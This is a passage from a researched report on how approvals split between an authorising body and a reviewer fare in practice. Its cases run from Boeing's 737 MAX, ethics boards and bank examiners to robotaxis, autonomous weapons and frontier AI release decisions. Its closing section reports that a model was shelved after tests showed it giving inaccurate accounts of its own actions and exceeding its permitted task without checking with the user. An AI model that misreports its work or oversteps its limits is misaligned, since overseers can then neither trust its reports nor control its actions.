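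Authorities abroad had also approved the MAX, but their approvals added little independent checking. Under agreements between governments, an authority usually accepts most of the findings made by the country that built an aircraft and concentrates on a few matters, such as unusual features and differences between the two sets of rules. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a foreign authority is unlikely to single out an unusual feature that the original authority hasn't noticed. If foreign authorities accept a finding that the FAA got wrong, their approvals give passengers no extra protection against that error.

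AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority. Some other authorities relied on the FAA less afterwards, at least for this aircraft. The European regulator did its own review and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did.

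### Many ethics boards for one study

An institutional review board is a committee that decides whether a study on human beings is ethical. When researchers ran one trial at many American hospitals, each hospital traditionally had its own board, and every board reviewed the same plan. This was a division by body, because the boards all answered the same question. They worked in parallel, and each could stop the study only at its own hospital.

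Jerry Menikoff, then director of the federal Office for Human Research Protections, criticised this arrangement in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Applied Clinical Trials' *Frustration IRB Bureaucracy Despotism* reports his view that duplicate reviews bring "relatively few benefits" and may even protect participants less well. The second claim seems odd, since an additional reviewer should only find more problems.

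A hypothetical example shows why the benefits can be small. Suppose that 50 hospitals plan to run a trial with a dangerous flaw, and that each hospital's board has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If the boards decide independently, five hospitals will go ahead on average. A single board with the same error rate would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the trial everywhere and a 10 per cent chance of letting all 50 hospitals go ahead, which also averages five. The other 49 reviews make it much less likely that every hospital goes ahead, but they do not reduce the average number that do. If each board reads a little less carefully because 49 others are reading the same plan, patients will face the flaw at more hospitals on average than with a single board.

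The boards may also find it hard to act on what they notice. Every hospital in a trial has to follow the same plan, so a board that wants to change it must persuade the organisers, who may then have to go back to the other 49 boards. It is easier to approve the plan and ask for new wording in the local consent form. Even a diligent board that is convinced of its own responsibility could face this problem, because it has little authority over the plan. A single board that reviews the trial for all the hospitals can insist on the change for everybody.

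The old rules allowed but did not encourage one board to rely on another's review. They also made each institution responsible for its own participants, which boards took to mean that each had to carry out a full review. The model of shared blame suggested holding every authority fully responsible. The drawback, as the ethics boards show, is that people who are each fully responsible will repeat each other's work even when the law lets them avoid it, and they may not repeat it carefully.

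The US government has since moved towards a single board. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted a single-board policy for the multi-site studies it pays for. In January 2017 the government added a similar requirement to the Common Rule, its general policy on research with human participants. Dove (2019), in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, calls this one of the most significant revisions to the policy. Critics had complained for years about false refusals, saying that local boards delayed or blocked ethical research. The NIH also adopted its policy mainly to make review faster and more efficient, so the change is not strong evidence that officials accepted Menikoff's more surprising claim about protection.

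Replies to the single-board policy concern what a central board can't see. In Relias Media's *NIH Policy on Review of Multicenter Studies*, the bioethicist Eric Juengst argues that local boards could adapt protection to their own participants. He also warns that the profit motive can bias a commercial board's review. A study's organisers may prefer a board that approves quickly, and under a single-board rule no other board would catch the resulting mistakes.

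One compromise is to give the two levels different questions. In an earlier pilot project for cancer trials, a central board of experts reviewed each plan first, and local boards could then approve it quickly on the basis of that review. Part of the aim was to free local boards to monitor the research at their own hospitals, which nobody else was well placed to do. Klitzman, Pivovarova and Lidz (2017), in *Single IRBs in Multisite Trials*, likewise consider what a single board would need to work with local boards. Under such a scheme, a local board would spend less time on each plan, but this would not be a sign of carelessness if it spent the time saved on monitoring.

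To test Menikoff's claim directly, researchers could plant the same flaw in several study plans, send some plans to one board and others to many, and tell each board how many other boards were reviewing the same plan. They could then count how many boards found the flaw and how many insisted on a correction, which would let them distinguish a loss of diligence from a loss of authority.

### Pathogen research that was never referred

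A reviewer can't check a case that the authoriser doesn't send it. From the end of 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services had a special review for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are viruses or other microbes made more transmissible or more harmful that might cause a pandemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is part of the department, had to refer a proposal for this review if it could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. But the NIH itself judged whether a proposal met this description, so the authoriser decided which cases the reviewer would see.

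A letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott, a Republican critic of the NIH, cites reports that the department's panel reviewed only three grants while it existed. The letter adds that guidance had told officials to "err on the side of inclusion". So few reviews don't prove that the NIH was avoiding review, because few proposals may have qualified. To find out, someone would need to examine the proposals that the NIH did not refer.

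Between 2014 and 2021, the NIH gave about $8 million to EcoHealth Alliance, a group that studied coronaviruses. Science Spies' *NIH Did Not Properly Track Group* (2023) reports that health officials added safeguards in 2016 and 2018 requiring the group to notify them if viruses in its experiments showed signs of becoming more dangerous. The NIH still did not refer the work for further review. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, pointed out that staff at the NIH institute responsible had identified concerns, yet the proposal did not even go to the institute's own review committee.

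The department's inspector general examined the grants. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* reports that the NIH used its discretion not to refer the research, because it had determined that the work did not involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and was not reasonably expected to create one. It also found that the NIH had identified possible risks but did not monitor the work effectively, or act in time when EcoHealth failed to meet some requirements. Fox News' *NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance money risky coronavirus research without proper oversight* reports that EcoHealth disputed whether it had missed a reporting deadline and whether an experiment had shown "enhanced virus growth" that it should have reported immediately.

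When NIH staff decided not to refer the work, they had noticed a risk and written conditions to deal with it. They may have honestly concluded that the work fell outside the definition, and the dispute about virus growth shows how much room for interpretation such definitions leave. But the NIH also had reasons to prefer that conclusion. Referring the work would cause delay and might lead to the refusal of research the agency wanted to fund, while not referring it would normally attract no attention.

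The poor monitoring afterwards looks like low diligence, but it can't be moral hazard created by the department's review, because the NIH had kept the case away from that review and could not expect it to catch anything. The NIH might instead have relied on EcoHealth to report problems in its own experiments, even though EcoHealth had the most to lose from reporting them.

A later veto works only if the reviewer can examine cases that the authoriser would rather not refer. The department could have asked for a brief summary of every proposal near the boundary and decided for itself which to examine. It could also have checked a random sample of the proposals that the NIH had decided not to refer. Either would have taken extra work, but the panel had done only three reviews and presumably had time.

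### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Bank supervision provides the most careful comparison of two authorities applying the same rules, although no reviewer has a veto over each examination. State-chartered banks in the United States answer both to their state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners can take turns inspecting a bank, with one inspection every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small.

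*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the examiners' decisions from 1996 to 2010. Each inspection ends in a rating from 1 to 5, where a higher number means greater concern. The rating summarises six aspects of the bank, including its capital, loan quality and management.

Comparing banks under lenient and strict supervisors would be misleading because banks can choose their regulators. A bank that plans risky loans might pick a charter with a lenient supervisor. If it failed, nobody could tell whether the supervisor had caused the failure or merely attracted a bank that was going to fail anyway. The rotation avoids this problem because state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, on a schedule that doesn't depend on its health. A consistent difference in their ratings must therefore come from the examiners.

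Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised them more often, partly reversing the federal decisions. The difference appeared in all six parts of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some banks began tidying up their accounts before a federal inspection, so the ratings may understate the true difference in strictness.

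The rotation covers only banks previously rated 1 or 2, most of them fairly small. The results therefore apply more to how examiners treat a healthy bank that is starting to weaken than to how they treat one already in crisis.

The ratings alone don't show which examiners worked harder. Suppose 80 banks in each of two states deserve a lower rating. The first state's examiners read every loan file and find the trouble at all 80 banks, but lower only 40 ratings because they expect the other banks to recover. The second state's examiners read half the files, find trouble at 40 banks, and lower all 40 ratings. Both states look half as strict as a federal agency that lowers all 80, but only the second has a problem with diligence, so more inspectors would help only there.

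Agarwal and colleagues' other results suggest that leniency explains much of the difference. State examiners actively raised ratings, whereas careless examiners would probably have left them unchanged. State examiners were also more lenient when the local economy was doing badly, and of the explanations the study tested, local unemployment had the largest effect. They seem to have been concerned about how a tough rating would affect local lending and jobs. Overwork might explain part of the pattern, since more banks get into trouble in a recession, leaving examiners less time for each one.

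The study also found that states with fewer staff and less money rated banks more leniently, which suggests they lacked capacity. It found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. State examiners therefore seem to have had both a softer standard and fewer resources to apply it, but without records of their hours or tests, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the lenient ratings.

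Agarwal and colleagues reject the idea that the arrangement is a sensible division of work, in which state examiners act like nurses who carry out a quick check and federal examiners act like doctors who follow with a thorough one. They argue that a nurse would not keep overturning the doctor's diagnosis, and that a sensible system would not be most lenient in hard times, when banks most need a thorough examination.

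States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones also had more bank failures, and the government lost more when it sold off their failed banks. A weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings. But the gap in leniency between an individual bank's two examiners also predicted whether that bank would later get into severe trouble, which is harder to attribute to the state's economy. The published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* is slightly more cautious than the earlier draft's, saying only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

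Before 1994, federal and state examiners both inspected a bank in every period, and afterwards they alternated. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision then became significantly more lenient, because the tougher examiner was no longer always there. When a strict reviewer has a veto, a lenient authoriser can't undo its refusal in this way. The model of European supervision predicts that a local supervisor may inspect less when a tougher central one decides. The rotation can't test this, because state examiners set their own ratings when it is their turn.

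### Which of the first examiners relaxed

None of these cases clearly shows an authoriser taking less care because a reviewer held a veto. The device firms are the most likely example. They knew that the FDA often repeated their reviews, and their lack of access to its databases doesn't explain why some left out a summary of their own work. Inexperience might explain it, because a firm that handles few files may not know what the FDA expects. The audits would be more informative if they compared experienced firms' work on devices whose reviews the FDA usually repeated with their work on equally simple devices whose reviews it usually accepted.

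A shortage of skill or independence explains more. State bank examiners were short of staff and worried about their local economies. Boeing's delegated employees worked for a company that wanted its aircraft approved, and they probably had more technical knowledge than anyone at the FAA who might have checked them. On the MAX, the lack of skill was clearest at the reviewer, the FAA, which had the legal power to refuse the aircraft but knew too little to use that power.

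The pathogen panel, by contrast, may have been able to judge the EcoHealth research but never received the proposal. MCAS is partly a similar case, since the FAA received documents about the software that didn't fully explain what it did. The ethics boards don't fit any of these descriptions well. They received every study, and any loss of care would come from the number of colleagues reading the same plan, which is closer to diffusion of responsibility than to reliance on a later veto.

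A penalty for every fault the reviewer catches, which worked well in the effort model, would therefore help in only some of these cases. It might make a device firm more careful, but it would not give the firm access to the FDA's records, and it would do little to protect a Boeing employee from his manager. It could make the NIH less willing to refer a doubtful proposal, since a case that never reaches the reviewer can't produce a penalty. Back-checks could help in more of these cases if they covered cleared files at the device firms, late design changes at Boeing and decisions not to refer at the NIH.

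## AI systems that already need more than one approval

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in a car with no driver. Autonomous weapons in the United States, chatbots in China, cloud services sold to US agencies and some high-risk AI systems in the European Union must also satisfy more than one authority. For most of these, the public record contains the rules but little about how carefully officials apply them. California is the main exception, because its agencies publish their reasoning and one of their approvals ended badly in 2023.

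### Two agencies for California's robotaxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is the authoriser. It decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads and approves the conditions in which they may run, such as area, hours, speed and weather. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates transport businesses, is the reviewer. It decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company needs the DMV's permit before the commission will approve paid driverless rides, and if the DMV suspends that permit, the commission's approval automatically stops.

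In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received permission to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On December 16, 2022, it asked the commission for permission to charge throughout the city at all hours. Cruise could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time, so the request was mainly about fares.

The CPUC's decision, *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), summarises the objections of San Francisco's transport agencies. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between May 29 and the end of 2022, most involving Cruise. Cruise cars had blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the commission to keep paid service out of downtown and peak hours, let the fleet grow only in steps, and give the public 30 days to study new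 performance data before any expansion. Thirty-nine other responses supported Cruise, including several from organisations of disabled people, who stood to gain a new way to travel.

Cruise replied that most of these complaints were for someone else to judge. It said the DMV was responsible for the technical performance of its cars, and the city for traffic enforcement, with officials who could cite the cars for non-moving violations. Those citations might cover parking in a bus lane, but apparently not driving over a fire hose.

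The commission largely agreed. Since the DMV had authority over whether the cars could drive safely, the commission would not change the area and hours the DMV had approved, or limit the fleet's size. It reviewed whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable. The plan had to cover, among other things, how passengers would identify the right car and what Cruise would do about a hostile person outside it. The commission's rules set no minimum for the cars' performance to date.

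In the same resolution, however, the commission calls passenger safety and public safety interdependent and expresses concern about "potential risks, known and unknown" as fleets grew. It therefore seems to have noticed the problem but decided that its current procedure was the wrong place to deal with it.

The commission also thought the city's evidence was weak. San Francisco had calculated that Cruise's cars were in collisions causing injury much more often than average human drivers. The commission pointed out that this calculation used only six months and about 790,000 miles of driving, and compared city streets with a national average. These objections were reasonable, but such limited data could hardly show that the cars were safe either. The commission still credited Cruise with "a good safety record", citing five collisions without injuries since June 2022. One commissioner, John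 Reynolds, acknowledged in the CPUC's announcement that there wasn't yet enough data to judge the cars against human drivers.

The commission dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" and promised to collect better data through a separate rulemaking. The Atomic Energy Commission's permit for the Lake Erie reactor also let a project proceed while officials worked on an open safety question. Unlike the reactor, Cruise's cars could operate in the meantime.

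On August 10, 2023, after two postponements and more than six hours of public comment, the commission approved the request by three votes to one. It approved a similar application from Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, the same day in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already offer free driverless rides at all hours, but the city still asked the commission to put the approvals on hold. The county transportation authority later requested a rehearing, complaining that the commission had set Cruise no conditions to prevent driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, even though it knew of more than 50 such cases (SFCTA, 2023).

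In *The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused the commission of having "passed the buck to the DMV". The criticism is partly fair. California's rules made the DMV responsible for vehicle safety, and a second agency that ignored such a division would repeat a lot of work. But state law also required the commission to promote public safety, and the narrow test it applied in 2023 came from its own 2020 decision. It could have proposed a wider test before it considered Cruise's request.

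### The collision and the suspension

On August 17, a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The commission had declined to limit the fleet because it considered this the DMV's responsibility. The DMV, as the authoriser, was therefore still paying attention to Cruise, at least after the crash.

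On the evening of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, and she was severely injured.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw at that meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV received a full copy on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the vehicles were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars ended the same day. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

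A refusal in August probably would not have prevented the October collision. The commission could veto Cruise's paid service but not the driving itself, so Cruise could have kept running its cars without fares, and the car that dragged the woman had no passenger in it. A refusal might have slowed the growth of the fleet, and conditions on how cars should behave around emergencies might have led Cruise to examine other unusual situations too, but both are guesses.

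In this case the reviewer, the commission, relied on the authoriser, the DMV. Nothing in the record suggests that the DMV examined Cruise less carefully because the commission would decide later. The commission's staff read the objections closely and answered them at length, so their behaviour doesn't look like the lapses of attention in the laboratory experiments. But they had defined their question so that the most worrying evidence fell outside it. Waymo went through the same procedure and kept its permits, so the division of work can't by itself explain what happened to Cruise.

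Under rules adopted on April 28, 2026, the California DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must report more about collisions and disclose how many miles their cars travel, which should make the next dispute over injury rates easier to settle.

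The rules also address the gap between the agencies and the city. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Manufacturers have to help train emergency crews and tell them how to move a car out of the way. The DMV can also issue preliminary notices that require a manufacturer to provide information.

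Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes a staged system of permits for heavy lorries, which California previously banned from operating without a driver. A company may need up to 500,000 miles of testing and must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe.

These changes strengthen the authoriser but don't widen what the commission examines before it allows fares. They may also give the commission more reason to leave road safety to the DMV. This could work well if the DMV uses its new powers before a serious accident and doesn't wait for complaints to reach it through the police.

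### Autonomous weapons, approved twice by nearly the same people

The Pentagon divides approval of autonomous weapons mainly by time. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these approvals are in addition to the standard weapons review.

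| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement over the use of force | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the system, its controls and the training allow for it |
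| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Almost every item in the first review has a counterpart in the second. Officials first check a design or a plan, then check what the developers built and tested. Leaving questions for the second review is sensible because the directive specifies what the later officials must find. The Atomic Energy Commission's permit for the Lake Erie reactor was vaguer about what research still had to prove.

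Two of the three offices that sign before development also sign at the second approval. If an Under Secretary for Policy skips a hard question before development, she or her successor will have to answer it later, and she can't assume that a separate agency will do so. But she may also be reluctant to reject a weapon that she earlier approved. The third signatory at the second approval is someone who didn't approve the development. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version, the same three offices signed both times. The change may owe more to the Pentagon splitting its old acquisition office in two in 2018 than to any theory of review.

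The first review also comes later than one would expect from its name. For major programmes, formal development starts at a milestone after the department has worked on the technology and reduced its main risks. For other weapons, it starts after a preliminary design review. The developers may therefore have spent years and a good deal of money before anyone asks the senior officials for permission. The second review doesn't cover tests, exercises or experiments, so troops can try out a prototype before that review takes place.

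Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, including many homing missiles
- weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they target equipment and an operator supervises them
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming

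The directive also excludes cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles entirely. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches would probably not need senior approval, but a drone that searches for and attacks enemy soldiers by itself would.

An exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. To prevent abuse, the directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, and it forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to, for example, its algorithms or targets take it outside the earlier approval.

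Even so, the army, navy or other body developing a weapon has to decide that the weapon needs senior review and submit it. The review of pathogen research had the same weakness, because the NIH chose which cases to refer. A working group can advise on whether a weapon qualifies, but only when the developing body asks. The directive does require department guidance to make developers document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Someone outside the developing body could use those documents to check the decision afterwards.

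The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the officials who would have carried it out can request the waiver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises this as a loophole. A waiver leaves nobody at the senior level responsible for the findings in the table, and the directive doesn't say that a review must follow once the emergency is over.

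### How often the Pentagon uses the review

The public knows very little about how officials have applied these rules. Human Rights Watch quotes a spokesperson as saying in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. A Congressional Research Service report that year also found no weapon known to have gone through it.

This could mean that the review put developers off, that developers designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, that the military had no weapon that needed approval at the time, or that someone failed to refer a weapon that should have been reviewed. The number alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and the same is true of a low refusal rate.

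The later record is no better. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process or would go through it. The same outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) still describes the department as largely unforthcoming. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep the details of new weapons secret, but it could probably publish how many weapons it exempted, approved, refused and waived each year without revealing much to an enemy.

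The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the department met it, so the approvals described here come from the 2023 text.

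Democratic senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

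The yearly review could matter as much as the rewrite. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The rules can now keep up with the technology more easily, but a weapon may take several years to develop, so officials could approve its development under one set of rules and decide whether to field it under another. Those who approve development would then know less about what the fielding review will catch. This might make them more careful, or it might persuade them that there is little point in settling questions that will be reopened under next year's rules.

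The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings, published on October 14. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

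The GAO's findings show that officials can have trouble following a policy when few people are available to explain it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The directive requires consistency with the department's AI principles at both reviews, and it also requires a monitoring system before fielding. Three under secretaries and a general are unlikely to check such things themselves, so the quality of their decisions depends on staff like the division's. The GAO's findings don't show how the senior review works, because it isn't clear that any of the ten projects needed one.

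### When one approval counts for everyone

The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction for defences against drones. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up their approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a military service may no longer repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use its documents to speed up their own approval. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

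In the effort model, this would give the first service to review a system less reason to relax, because it can't expect another to repeat its work. But it may take only as much care as its own use of the system justifies. Suppose that the navy plans to buy 10 units and the army later buys 1,000, relying on the navy's review. An extra week of testing that would be worthwhile for 1,010 units might not be for 10. To have a reason to do that testing, the navy would need to know about the army's plans and preferably get some of the army's money.

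The memo also makes it more work to refuse a request. Anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Officials who find low or manageable risk in testing are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. If an authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. This puts pressure on the authority, but a missed deadline doesn't grant permission automatically, as it would under deemed approval. The memo, as ExecutiveGov describes it, adds no comparable burden for approving a faulty system. People can die if approval is slow while drones are attacking a base, so the tradeoff may be worthwhile. Still, the memo will probably lead to more false approvals as well as fewer false refusals.

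Civilian agencies have relied on one another's approvals for longer. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives them a shared security assessment of cloud services, including cloud-based AI services, but each agency must still authorise a service for its own use. Under a December 2022 law, an agency must presume the shared assessment is adequate, but it remains responsible for the security of its own information.

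Under FedRAMP's traditional route, one agency sponsors a service, examines it and authorises it. FedRAMP's central office then reviews the file so that other agencies can reuse it. The sponsor is therefore an authoriser for the whole government, although it bears only its own share of the risk. In 2025 FedRAMP began piloting 20x, a route that needs no sponsor and relies more on automated evidence.

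Agencies have reused each other's work. The GAO reported in December 2019 that the number of agency authorisations through FedRAMP had grown from 390 to 926 in about two years. But 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed said they didn't always use the programme, even though they were required to. These figures are evidence only of whether agencies used the shared assessment. They don't show how carefully officials read the file before signing, or whether sponsors examined services less thoroughly because the central office would check them again.

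Officials may also take FedRAMP approval of an AI system to mean more than it does. FedRAMP checks security matters such as who can access an agency's data and how the company handles a break-in. A chatbot could pass and still give wrong answers about tax or help someone plan a cyberattack. An agency can sensibly save effort by relying on the shared approval for security, but if it assumes that someone has also tested the model's behaviour, that behaviour may go untested.

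### Provincial and central examination in China

In China, the reviewer and authoriser are two levels of the same organisation, the Cyberspace Administration. Under rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, generative AI services for the public need a security assessment and a filing with the administration if they could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company applies to the provincial office, which examines the file and can ask for corrections. The central office in Beijing then makes the final decision.

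The tests mainly check what a service says. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions about prohibited or harmful content, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. This last limit, which is unusual, stops companies from passing by making a chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The company runs these tests and reports the results, so both offices may start from the same evidence and miss the same faults.

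The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 applications had registered only with provincial offices, because they were built on models that had already completed the central process. For these, the provincial office relies on Beijing's earlier decision about the model, which reverses the usual order of provincial review followed by central review.

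These figures count only successful applications, not those that provincial offices sent back or that Beijing refused after a province had cleared them. A provincial office might screen hard to avoid embarrassment in front of its superiors. It might equally pass doubtful cases upward, especially if the local government wants its AI companies to grow. There is no good public evidence for either. The most useful figure would be the number of faults Beijing finds in files from each province.

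### Certificates and market checks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. These duties are separate from the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and loans, the company does this assessment itself.

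Under the EU AI Act, outside examiners called notified bodies have a larger role in two areas. The first is biometrics, such as identifying people from their faces. A company can assess its own biometric system if it fully follows recognised European standards, but otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body. The second is products that already need outside certification under other laws. For these, the Act as adopted in 2024 adds the AI requirements to the existing examination. Certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the notified body can withdraw one if the system no longer complies.

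National market surveillance authorities can intervene after a system is on sale. They can demand documents, order the company to correct a fault, and have the system withdrawn or recalled, even if a notified body certified it. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, and challenge a company's claim that its system isn't high-risk, which lets them take up cases that nobody referred.

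The main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July 27 has moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. There is therefore no record yet of how carefully notified bodies examine systems under these duties, or how often market authorities overturn their certificates.

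The risk of relying on a later check depends on whether a notified body or the company itself assesses the system. A notified body knows that a market authority could expose a careless certificate, but also that the authority won't routinely examine every system. In that respect, the authority's check is more like a back-check than a second approval. Where companies assess themselves, the authority may be the first outsider to examine the system, and by then people may already have lost jobs or loans because of it.

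The Act makes one exception to this separation. When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs outside certification, the market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body. It therefore knows the system well if someone later complains, but it would have to overturn its own certificate to withdraw the system.

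## How frontier models are cleared for release in 2026

The company that trained a frontier model decides whether to release it, usually after its own tests and sometimes after tests by a government agency or a private firm. Frontier models don't need the outside certificates that the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems, and no US federal law requires a licence for them. Governments can press for changes before release or restrict a model afterwards, and the US government did both in 2026. But most of the people who examine a model before release, and most of those who can refuse approval, work for the developer.

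### Who decides inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and advises whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and can reject the group's advice. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

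Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the decision together. Before releasing a model that might need stronger safeguards, they had to send their reasoning to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The trust could not veto the release of a particular model. Both companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the details may have changed.

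Formally, OpenAI's chief executive authorises a release, and the board's committee reviews it and can veto it. But the committee learns about a model largely from the managers who want to release it. It has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but much of the real authority probably stays with management.

A company also has different incentives from a public agency. It loses the revenue if it refuses a sound model, but strangers may suffer most of the damage if it clears a harmful one. Its managers could therefore apply too low a standard to the test results, even if its staff tested the model diligently.

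However, companies can always choose to stop. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that when technology leaders wanted to slow down, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Later that month, OpenAI refused to release one of its models.

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

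On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user.

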